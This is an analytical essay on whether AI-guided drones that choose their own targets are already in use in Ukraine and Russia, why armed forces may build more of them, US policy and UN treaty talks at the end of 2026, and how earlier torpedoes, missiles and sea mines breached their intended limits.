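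In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* attributes the figure to the ministry and to Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency. None of these accounts gives the starting number, so the rise could have been, for example, from 500 strikes to 5,000 or from 5,000 to 50,000. Those totals would be very different shares of the hundreds of thousands of drones Ukraine uses each month.

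Brave1 and the ministry also ran a comparative trial, which RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) describes. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept their hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass, which six of the seven achieved.

That is an easy test to pass by luck. If a module hits with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, its chance of at least two hits in three is

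3p² − 2p³.

A module that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 80% of the time has about a 90% chance. Six passes out of seven is roughly what we would expect if a typical module hit 75% of the time. Seven companies are too few for a precise estimate, but the result marks progress. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) reports that as recently as May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the technology worked "mediocrely".

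Claims about hit rates in combat come from people who make, buy or use the guidance. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* repeats a 2024 estimate from an unnamed Ukrainian official. CSIS collected another estimate in interviews with officers and manufacturers. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a third claim for its TFL-1 module, which starts at $150 and adds 10% to 20% to a drone's price.

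| Who made the claim | Hit rate without AI guidance | Hit rate with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukrainian official, 2024 (GZERO Media) | 30–50% | 80%, as a prediction |
| Officers and manufacturers, about early 2025 (CSIS) | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| The Fourth Law, about its own module (Hindustan Times) | Not given | Two to five times higher |

The estimates agree more closely on the rate with guidance than on the rate without it, which depends heavily on jamming and the pilot's skill. CSIS summarises its own figures as a three- to fourfold improvement, but a rise from 10% to 80% would be eightfold. It adds that Ukrainian forces expect to hit within a "reasonable radius", not at a specific point on the target. Guidance probably helps a lot, but nobody outside the armed forces is likely to know exactly how much.

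None of these figures covers what happens to the drones that miss. At a hit rate of 75%, 250 of every 1,000 guided drones come down somewhere other than the target. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. If software lost the vehicle and followed the debris instead, that was a small breach of the target limit, harmless because the drone hit only debris. The published rules of the Brave1 trial do not mention a second vehicle that the drone had to avoid, so a module could apparently pass without showing that it stays on the right object in traffic.

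The ministry's figures on recognition have the same gap. Its Avengers software, which Ukrainian companies can use to train models for their drones, detects 70% of the enemy equipment in the army's video streams and takes 2.2 seconds for each item. The ministry does not say how often the software marks something that is not enemy equipment, so the 70% could come from a strict threshold or from one loose enough to produce many false detections.

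### Has routine use begun?

Autonomous Weapons Watch, which tracks such weapons, found that by August 2026 no weapon in routine use worked fully autonomously from detection to strike, according to the Bulgarian news article *ООН предупреди за оръжия, които могат да убиват без човешка намеса* (Vesti.bg, 2026). The ICRC calls autonomous weapons "already a reality", but *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the United Nations and the Red Cross had not confirmed their use on the battlefield that month.

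This dispute is partly about definitions. The ICRC counts mines and ships' close-in guns as autonomous weapons, whereas Autonomous Weapons Watch's finding makes sense only for newer weapons with AI. Even among these, the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous is unclear. The Bulgarian article says semi-autonomous drones are already in mass use and defines them as drones whose operator chooses "the area or the general target". If a person chooses only the area and software chooses the object, both the ICRC and the Pentagon would call the weapon autonomous.

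Ukraine's Hornet is the most important case. Janes (2026), a publisher of defence intelligence, reported in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of these loitering munitions in three months. A defence source told Janes that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting, which would mean more than 5,000 such attacks, or over 50 a day. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and then use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026).

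It is unclear who "they" are. If the drones find the targets and attack without anyone's approval, routine use of learned autonomous weapons has begun, and on a large scale. If operators watch the video and confirm each target, the Hornet has a very good form of last-stage guidance. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry describes something closer to the second arrangement, in which a drone under manual guidance switches to autonomous control for the final approach. But the ministry is describing AI strike drones in general. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, so the same drone might have a person's approval for one attack and not for the next.

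The numbers reported for Russia are smaller, but the descriptions are clearer. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day that detect, classify and select targets, and need no operator to authorise the strike. The description fits the V2U, which Tom's Hardware says has been in combat since February 2025. The institute called these flights tests, in groups of two to six drones, and concluded that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. But at that rate Russia would launch about 900 to 1,500 a month, so "tests" probably understates their use.

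The self-targeting Molniya may still be closer to a real trial. Ukraine's preliminary assessment is that its main operators are the 50th Varyag Unmanned Systems Brigade and Rubicon, two formations that try out Russia's newest drones near Zaporizhzhia. Investigators have also found Jetson Orin computers in an upgraded Shahed attack drone and in the S-71M cruise missile. The Insider dates the missile's computer to March 2025. As with the Molniya, the computer alone does not prove that software chooses the target. On 2 December 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, describes them as having autonomous guidance. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but that does not mean the drones over Kyiv did so.

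Reports about the United States are weaker still, and its use of learned self-targeting weapons against Iran remains unproven. Analysts have recorded the use of autonomous weapons in American strikes on Iran, according to an AFP report carried by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, but the report gives no weapon, date or place. More detailed accounts describe software that helps people choose targets. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* reports that the US used software, including Palantir's Maven, to identify and rank targets for air strikes. Mako describes AI-assisted targeting in which a person makes the final decision. Such software can contribute to terrible mistakes, but it is not a stimulus-response weapon.

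The evidence suggests that Russia has gone beyond isolated experiments and that Ukraine may have done so on a larger scale. Autonomous Weapons Watch's finding holds only if Russia's daily flights count as trials and people approve the Hornet's targets. Outsiders may not be able to check either condition. A drone that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that waits for a person, so investigators need the software to tell them apart. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its drone software to keep Russia from copying it. The Molniya that Ukraine shot down in July had a circuit designed to blow it up if anyone opened its top cover.

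## Will armed forces build more of them?

Armed forces will very probably build more weapons that choose their own targets, although most of the reasons they give only justify weapons with less autonomy. They want drones that keep working under jamming, strike quickly, need few pilots and cost little. Automatic guidance in the last stage of flight, or a cable in place of the radio link, provides much of this while a person still picks the target. Letting the weapon choose the target makes the biggest difference far behind the enemy's front line and in defence against missiles and other drones.

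### Jamming

A jammer disrupts a drone's radio link with noise. The noise is strongest near the jammer, which often stands beside whatever it protects, so pilots tend to lose the video feed in the last few hundred metres. Last-stage guidance suits this problem because the pilot needs the feed only until the target is marked.

Fibre-optic cable is another way to avoid jamming. The drone unrolls a glass fibre behind it as it flies, and the fibre carries video and commands that radio jammers can't block. The pilot can still break off the attack in the last second, which is impossible with a drone that has lost its link. But the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives, the fibre can snag or break, and it commonly reaches only 10 to 20 kilometres, though some spools are longer.

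Targets that stay in one place, such as a fuel depot, need neither, because terrain matching can bring a drone to known coordinates.

That leaves moving targets beyond the reach of a cable. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes an hour to reach a road 100 kilometres behind the front, and a truck spotted there at launch may by then be 50 kilometres away, so nobody can choose the truck in advance. Someone can approve the target on arrival if the drone carries a satellite terminal or another aircraft relays its signal, but both add cost, and an enemy can attack both links. If neither link works, the software has to choose the target, or the drone is of little use against trucks. Ukraine uses its Hornet drones to hunt for targets in this kind of area.

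### Speed, pilots and cost

In a targeting doctrine they revised in April 2026, American planners wrote that the speed of future war, together with rivals' progress in AI, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine is unpublished, and the quotation comes from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

The argument from speed is sound for missile defence. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away and the missile flies at 900 metres a second, it arrives in 28 seconds. In that time the crew must recognise it and decide whether to fire, and the interceptor must reach it. Most attacks on ground targets are slower. A drone that detects a truck from 500 metres away needs 18 seconds to reach it at 100 kilometres an hour, and a person who can already see the image can usually approve or reject the strike in that time. Speed is therefore mainly a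 reason to build automatic defences, which many armed forces already own, and perhaps drones that intercept other drones.

The shortage of operators is a better argument, but it applies less widely than it seems to. Suppose a pilot flies each drone for the full 30 minutes from launch to impact, and so can make two attacks an hour. Last-stage guidance hardly changes that rate, because it takes over only for the final minute or so. But if software also flies the drone and searches the area, and a person spends one minute checking the picture of each target and approving the attack, that person can handle 60 attacks an hour. Automating the flight and the search therefore saves 29 minutes of a person's time per attack, and removing the approval saves one more.

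This arithmetic assumes that targets turn up one at a time. If 100 drones each find a truck at the same moment and ten people check the pictures, the last drone waits ten minutes, and the truck it found may have left by then. Approval also needs a link that can carry a picture. A shortage of operators therefore gives an army reason to use self-targeting drones mainly when it attacks in large waves or when jamming has already cut the link.

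Low cost favors drones whether a person or the drone picks the target. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) gives an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, and people still fly most of Ukraine's drones. Guidance lowers the cost per hit. If a $1,000 drone hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $6,700. Adding a $150 guidance module that raises the rate to 75%, in line with what Ukrainian officers told CSIS, cuts that to about $1,500. Self-targeting would also save some of the pilot's time, but each drone that attacked a wrecked tank or a barn by mistake would raise the cost per hit.

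Low prices do matter indirectly. An army that can afford hundreds of thousands of drones may find it harder to train pilots than to buy the aircraft, and the number of pilots would then limit how many drones it could fly.

### Fear of rivals

The last argument, that the other side will build such weapons anyway, does not depend on any of these calculations. In January, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said that military AI would be a race and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and some defence leaders think rivals may compel the United States to develop them.

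An enemy's having these weapons is not by itself a strong reason to use them. If an enemy has drones that hunt trucks, an army needs to hide its trucks and shoot down the drones, and having its own truck-hunting drones will not protect the trucks. Copying the enemy makes sense if the weapon is useful in its own right, which again depends on jamming, speed and operators.

Fear of rivals is stronger as a reason to develop these weapons. Planners do not know how useful self-targeting will be, but they can prepare for it cheaply because a drone with a camera and an onboard computer may need only different software. This fear is therefore likely to lead armed forces to build many weapons that can choose their own targets, while saying that the weapons do not do so.

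### What holds commanders back

Officers have their own reasons to distrust a weapon they cannot predict. The US Navy once withdrew an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk missile that had to search for its target after a long flight. In *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Broadband Breakfast quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, as saying that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the last revision of Directive 3000.09 as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he is not very worried about the next revision because he trusts the military to put reliability first.

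That trust is reasonable only if someone measures the reliability, because a commander who would reject an unreliable weapon has to know that it is unreliable. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. Six had identified risks in using their project in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it after it entered service, KJZZ reports. The office that teaches the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The administration has also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's main testing office by two-thirds.

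Friendly fire is a more immediate deterrent. Both armies in Ukraine drive Soviet-designed tanks and ordinary pickup trucks, so a classifier that recognises vehicles by shape often can't distinguish one side's from the other's. The simplest remedy is to send self-targeting drones only where there are no friendly troops. But this shifts the risk to civilians, who are the people most likely to be driving pickup trucks deep behind enemy lines, where such drones are most useful.

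In June Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, warned in a letter to Hegseth that if an American autonomous weapon killed an ally's soldiers or civilians, the ally might close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy would then have a motive to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. Gallego cites no case in which this has happened, but the risk he describes is a reason for even a government indifferent to foreign casualties to test carefully.

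The laws of war also restrain armies, though they do not ban autonomous weapons as a class. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take feasible precautions (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A commander who does not know exactly what the weapon will hit can still weigh the likely harm in an empty stretch of sea, but much less easily in a town.

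Public opinion is mostly hostile, but not firmly. When Ipsos surveyed 28 countries in late 2020 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. In experiments published in 2016, Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop such weapons if they feared that others were developing them, and more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. Governments tend to make both arguments in wartime, so opposition in surveys is a poor guide to what voters will tolerate then.

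### When a supplier refuses

A company can also decline to sell. In January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, refused to drop contract terms against their use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026), and Hegseth then moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

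In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in mid-November that the appeals court's ruling still stood.

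The dispute has little direct effect on the weapons in Ukraine, because a drone that recognises trucks needs only a small classifier and a computer that costs a few hundred dollars, and no single company controls either. Suppliers' refusals matter more for planning systems built on large models. Anthropic's objection may also be temporary, since NDTV describes it as a judgement that the technology isn't yet reliable enough.

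The government has also set out to weaken this restraint. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. He also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.

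### American policy at the end of 2026

The revised targeting doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It predicts future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. It warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide any.

When Bloomberg asked about the document, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, which is about the future, while the reply is about the present. But the official did not specify which decisions are critical, and the reply is about AI, so it does not cover a ship's close-in gun that fires automatically by a fixed rule.

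Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then picks its own target. The directive doesn't require a human operator in the loop, although another official told NOTUS that, under the directive, an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

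The June memorandum's deadline for updating the directive passed in early September. As far as is publicly known, the new version had not appeared by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. After the update, a review is due every year.

The memorandum still requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A drone with no radio link would fail this test if the test applies to each flight, but might pass if corrective action can mean changing the software before the next launch. The updated directive could settle the question, and its answer would be strong evidence of which weapons the United States intends to field.

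Congress may settle the question first. Liang reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence law that would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision, provide a way to intervene or end an attack, and record how they selected targets. A strict reading would rule out a radio-silent drone that chooses its own target. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, which would supply much of the evidence that outsiders now lack. But in the same draft the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of such technology, and the corresponding House draft leaves more of the detail to the Pentagon.

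The clearest sign of what the Pentagon wants is the Autonomous Warfare Command it is setting up. Hegseth announced the command on 30 September, with a four-star officer (the highest peacetime rank) in charge. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that schedules the nomination of a commander by 7 January 2027 and an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A full combatant command needs a law from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass one.

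The command's approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". This gives one headquarters the task of acquiring drones in very large numbers, and the more drones there are, the more each operator has to supervise. But remotely piloted drones would also fit that description, so the command's creation does not prove that the Pentagon has decided to field weapons that choose their own targets.

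### Russia, China, Ukraine and the United Nations

In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. A similar vote in 2025 was 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

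China's abstention fits what Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described to AFP as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". A working paper that China submitted to the Geneva talks in 2022 is an example. It favoured prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but the characteristics it listed for them included being impossible to stop once started and evolving by learning from their surroundings. The trained drones now in use carry a fixed network, so a ban on those terms would not cover them if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list.

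Ukraine's government officially keeps a person in each decision to attack, but Ukrainian companies are working on autonomous swarms. A former defence minister has also started a project described as a "Manhattan Project" for killer robots in a headline listed in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, which gives it an obvious reason to keep the option of letting weapons attack without a human decision.

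The First Committee cannot bind anyone. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. They decide by consensus, so each has a veto. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules, and about 100 countries supported adopting such rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted a treaty within a year.

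The result was the two-year mandate already described. Experts are to recommend whether the eventual text should be binding. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, quotes Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, complaining that states were "pushing the can down the road". Advocacy groups put most of the blame for obstructing the talks on Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and told reporters that the path to a binding instrument is "still open", Anews reports. Both may be right, but armed forces will have no new international rule to obey for at least two years, and drones in Ukraine go from trial to mass use faster than that.

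### Should states ban them?

Most organisations that campaign against "killer robots" want to ban only some autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants to prohibit those whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. The ICRC's proposal would outlaw the quadcopters that Ukraine reportedly tested near Bakhmut in 2024, because they searched for soldiers. It would probably still allow a drone that hunts only radars, with limits on where and for how long it may search. *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026), in Transformer, argues that a "ban or bust" debate may hide points on which states already agree.

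Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, argues that these weapons risk unlawful and indiscriminate killing and make it harder to hold anyone accountable. States that resist a treaty can answer that existing law already applies, and that the commander who launches the weapon is responsible for distinguishing civilians and judging proportionality. This answer works for a short attack on a column of tanks in open country, but it is much less convincing if the weapon searches for an hour, because the scene may have changed since the commander judged it. This problem justifies strict limits on time and area, but it justifies a complete ban only for weapons whose target profile cannot exclude what the law protects. A profile of a human body is the clearest example, since it also fits a soldier who is surrendering.

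The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI, has warned since its open letter of 2015 that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so if the major powers start an arms race, the weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap to mass-produce and easy for terrorists and warlords to buy. The UN human rights office gave a similar warning before the Geneva conference. Sceptics reply that a treaty will not stop a criminal gang from fixing a small computer to a hobby drone. But Kalashnikovs are widespread because states manufactured tens of millions of them and lost track of many. A gang can already buy the parts of a self-targeting drone, but reliable software, trained on military vehicles and tested in battle, is harder to get, and armies are funding its development.

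Kyle Bogosian concluded in his 2019 essay *On AI Weapons* that lethal autonomous weapons are more likely to be good than bad, though he thought the balance very uncertain. The humanitarian argument for them is that they spare the soldiers who would otherwise fight, do not shoot out of fear or revenge, and could be more accurate. The White House makes a related claim in the June memorandum, that AI can help forces carry out precise operations that minimise harm to civilians.

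That could be true, and if so, a ban would lead to more deaths. But judging the argument requires figures on how often self-targeting drones attack the wrong thing, which the hit rates published in Ukraine do not measure. A machine's lack of anger also does not protect civilians if an officer has set the target profile to include anyone who moves.

Gallego, like Simmons-Edler and colleagues, worries that such weapons make it easier to go to war. But piloted drones and cruise missiles also keep a country's own soldiers out of danger, so a leader can already fight a weak enemy without losing soldiers. Weapons that choose their own targets would add to the temptation to go to war mainly by letting one crew launch far more attacks.

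The hardest objection to any treaty is that compliance would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can turn a drone that waits for human approval into one that chooses its own targets. Even if both sides would prefer a world without such weapons, each has to worry that the other is only pretending to comply. Supporters of a treaty point out that states have agreed to weapons bans without inspections before. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, interviewed in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, cites the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which other states concluded over the objections of major military powers.

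Those treaties are only partly encouraging. Armies gave up blinding lasers, which they hardly needed. Landmines were more useful, and in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania moved to leave the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A rule against self-targeting weapons is likely to last where the weapons add least to what armies can already do. Near the front line, drone pilots using cables or last-stage guidance can already attack individual soldiers, so a ban on weapons that target people would weaken armies less than a ban on drones that hunt vehicles far behind the line. It would still hurt an army that is short of pilots, and the governments that voted against the October resolution have not accepted even this narrower ban.

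## Did earlier weapons stay within limits after release?

Earlier weapons only partly stayed within their limits after release. Fuel, batteries and gravity almost always limited how far and how long a weapon could travel. Devices meant to make a weapon harmless failed more often than their makers claimed, and limits on what a weapon would attack failed when something other than the intended target gave off the same signal. The evidence for some cases comes from surviving witnesses or an official inquiry, while other cases rest on a wartime newspaper or a poorly sourced story.

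### Torpedoes

In 1943 both the United States and Germany began using torpedoes that steered towards the sound of propellers, and each had to keep the new weapon away from its own side. Aircraft dropped the American Mark 24 on submarines as they dived. The torpedo then circled for up to ten minutes until its microphones picked up a loud enough noise. An Allied escort ship nearby would have sounded much like a target, so the designers made the torpedo stop homing and go back to circling if it rose above about 12 metres. A pressure gauge enforced this limit regardless of propeller noise. The limit also protected enemy submarines on the surface. There is no well-known case of a Mark 24 sinking an Allied ship, though such a sinking might have gone unrecognised in the middle of a convoy battle.

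The German T5 torpedo could not have a depth ceiling, because its targets were surface ships. The friendly vessel most at risk was the submarine that fired it, so the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres before it began to home, and crews had orders to dive deep or keep silent after firing. Some histories attribute the loss of two German submarines, U-972 and U-377, in the winter of 1943–44 to the T5. Both vanished without survivors, so this is a guess. If it is right, the torpedoes followed their rule by attacking the loudest propeller in reach, and the limit that failed was one that depended on the crew diving deep or keeping silent.

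The T5's target profile was little more than loudness, and the Allies exploited this within weeks of the torpedo's first widespread use in September 1943. Escort ships began to tow noisemakers, which the British called Foxer, several hundred metres behind them, although the noise also drowned out the escorts' own sonar. A T5 would turn towards the noisemaker, which was too small to hit, and circle it until its battery ran out. The battery therefore still limited the attack even when the target profile failed completely.

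Torpedoes without homing could turn back too. On 25 October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired the last of its 24 torpedoes, a type with only a gyroscope to keep it straight, at a ship in the Taiwan Strait. The torpedo broke the surface, veered left and circled back. The captain, Richard O'Kane, ordered emergency speed, but the torpedo hit the stern about 20 seconds after firing. Seventy-eight men died. O'Kane was on the bridge and one of nine survivors, so the evidence is first-hand. *Tullibee*, another American submarine, probably sank the same way north of Palau in March 1944, but only one man survived to describe it.

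These were breaches because the torpedoes left the course their crews had set, but they had nothing to do with recognising a target. Requiring a minimum run before the warhead arms may not protect the submarine, because the mechanism measures how far the torpedo has travelled, which may be much more than its distance from the submarine. For example, if a warhead arms after 400 metres and a jammed rudder sends the torpedo round a circle 130 metres across, one lap is about 408 metres (π × 130), so the torpedo arms just before it gets back to its starting point. A better safeguard is a device that stops or disarms a torpedo that turns too far. One version of the American Mark 29 torpedo, designed in 1945, had an anti-circular-run device, but the Navy cancelled that torpedo before it entered service.

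### The missile that searched for ships

The anti-ship Tomahawk, which the US Navy deployed in the 1980s, had much more freedom than a torpedo. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* describes how the crew launched it in the general direction of a ship. The missile began to weave from side to side some distance short of the ship's expected position. A receiver searched for enemy radar signals, and the missile's own radar looked for a ship to lock on to.

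Fuel reliably limited how long the missile could fly, but the area limit was much looser than it looks on a chart. The missile could fly about 250 nautical miles, which takes roughly half an hour. In that time a warship moving at 30 knots can travel 15 nautical miles in any direction, so when the missile arrives, the target may be anywhere in a circle of π × 15², or about 700 square nautical miles. If there is one merchant ship for every 100 square nautical miles of sea, the circle also contains about seven merchant ships. Doubling the flight time would quadruple the circle's area and raise that number to about 28. The missile's radar receiver could help pick out the warship, but only if the warship's radar was on.

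The Navy never fired this missile in combat, so nobody knows how often it would have attacked the wrong ship. Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*, a hobbyist's page, says that the Navy withdrew it in 1994 and converted the missiles to attack targets on land. The reason is poorly documented. In *Tomahawk ASM*, a contributor to a wargamers' forum recalls that it was too difficult to target distant ships with a slow missile that received no updates in flight. The arithmetic supports this, but it is only one person's recollection. Other possible reasons are that the Soviet fleet, the missile's main target, had just ceased to be a threat, and that land-attack Tomahawks had proved useful against Iraq in 1991. The withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence that officers distrusted the missile than people sometimes suggest.

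The Navy now wants to be able to attack ships with Tomahawks again. A new seeker for this was in development in fiscal year 2024, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's main testing office. Current Tomahawks have a data link, so a crew can make the search area much smaller by sending an updated target position during the flight.

### Flight 1812

On 4 October 2001 a Siberia Airlines passenger jet flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk exploded over the Black Sea at about 11,000 metres, killing all 78 people on board. Ukrainian and Russian forces were holding an air-defence exercise in Crimea at the time. The Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow body that investigates air accidents in former Soviet states, concluded that a Ukrainian S-200 missile had hit the plane by accident.

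According to an early account by American officials, another missile had already destroyed the target drone, so the S-200 flew on, locked on to the airliner some 250 kilometres further away and exploded 15 metres above it. An S-200 steers by radar waves that a ground station sends out and the target reflects, so its target profile is roughly "a strong enough echo from this beam". Once the drone was gone, an airliner in the same beam could fit that profile.

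The exercise had a set area and a designated target, and the missile was supposed to destroy itself if it missed. If the American account is right, all of these limits failed, and the attack was a clear breach. The crew may have been able to recall the missile, because an S-200 has nothing to follow once the ground radar stops illuminating the target. At an assumed 1.5 kilometres a second, the missile would have taken nearly three minutes to fly the extra 250 kilometres. Presumably nobody at the radar realised where it was going.

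Ukraine disputed much of this. Its military first said the missile had destroyed itself over the sea. Later its defence ministry argued in court that the system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones would have prevented an attack on a Soviet-made airliner, and a Kyiv appeals court cleared the ministry in 2007. But the existence of that system doesn't show that it worked. Some Ukrainian officials had admitted that their forces had probably shot down the plane, and the government paid the families about $15 million without accepting legal responsibility. The committee's conclusion is probably right, though it is unclear exactly why the self-destruct mechanism failed.

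### Sea mines and the one-hour rule

A sea mine can stay active for decades, whereas a torpedo runs for minutes. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both sides laid contact mines in deep water for the first time. Merrill writes in *Sea Mines, The Submarines' Adversary and Weapon* that mines broke loose in storms or because their moorings were badly designed, and sank neutral merchant ships in the Yellow Sea. Russia also lost two ships to its own mines, which had stayed in place but had been laid in a hurry. Those sinkings were errors within the limits, because the mines' only target profile was a hull.

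The 1907 Hague convention on these mines, which the U.S. Department of State has published in full, forbids drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. It also forbids anchored mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose, and torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing. Each rule requires a device inside the weapon to make it harmless, so its safety does not depend on anyone finding it again.

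The rest of the convention is much weaker. States whose mines did not yet comply only had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention applies only to wars in which every country fighting is a party to it, and Russia, among others, never ratified it.

The US Navy could already build mines that disabled themselves when Bagby (1925) wrote *Naval Mining and Naval Mines*. It designed its anchored mines to become ineffective if they broke adrift, and fitted its drifting mines with a valve that sank them an hour after laying. Bagby had been the mining officer of an American squadron, so his account of American mines is good evidence, but his account of other navies' mines is second-hand. He thought that navies in the First World War had "quite generally disregarded" the rules requiring such safeguards, unless obeying them helped the side that laid the mines. That exception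 makes sense because a navy that expects to use the same water soon has its own reason to want its mines to stop working.

Governments at war also had reasons to exaggerate. In August 1914, less than three weeks after Britain entered the war, the Admiralty accused Germany of scattering mines on trade routes and said these mines did not become harmless after a certain number of hours. In the same statement, reprinted in *The Use of Submarine Mines* (1915), the Admiralty said Britain had so far laid no mines.

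The neutral Dutch counted 918 mines washed up on their coast by March 1916, according to *Peril from Drifting Mines* (1917), an article in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion. Dutch officials classified 484 as British, 58 as French, 175 as German and 201 as unknown. The article is hostile to Germany and infers that the unknown mines were German, since the British and French marked theirs. Even if that is true, more than half of the mines were British.

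Not all the stray mines were live, however. The article, citing unnamed diplomats, says very few of the German mines were dead, but the Dutch government avoided saying which mines still worked. The count is therefore good evidence that anchor cables often broke, but it doesn't show reliably how often the safety devices failed. It doesn't give a failure rate for the cables either, because nobody knows how many loose mines sank or drifted elsewhere. Estimates of the number laid in the war also differ, with Bagby giving about 204,500 and Merrill more than 300,000.

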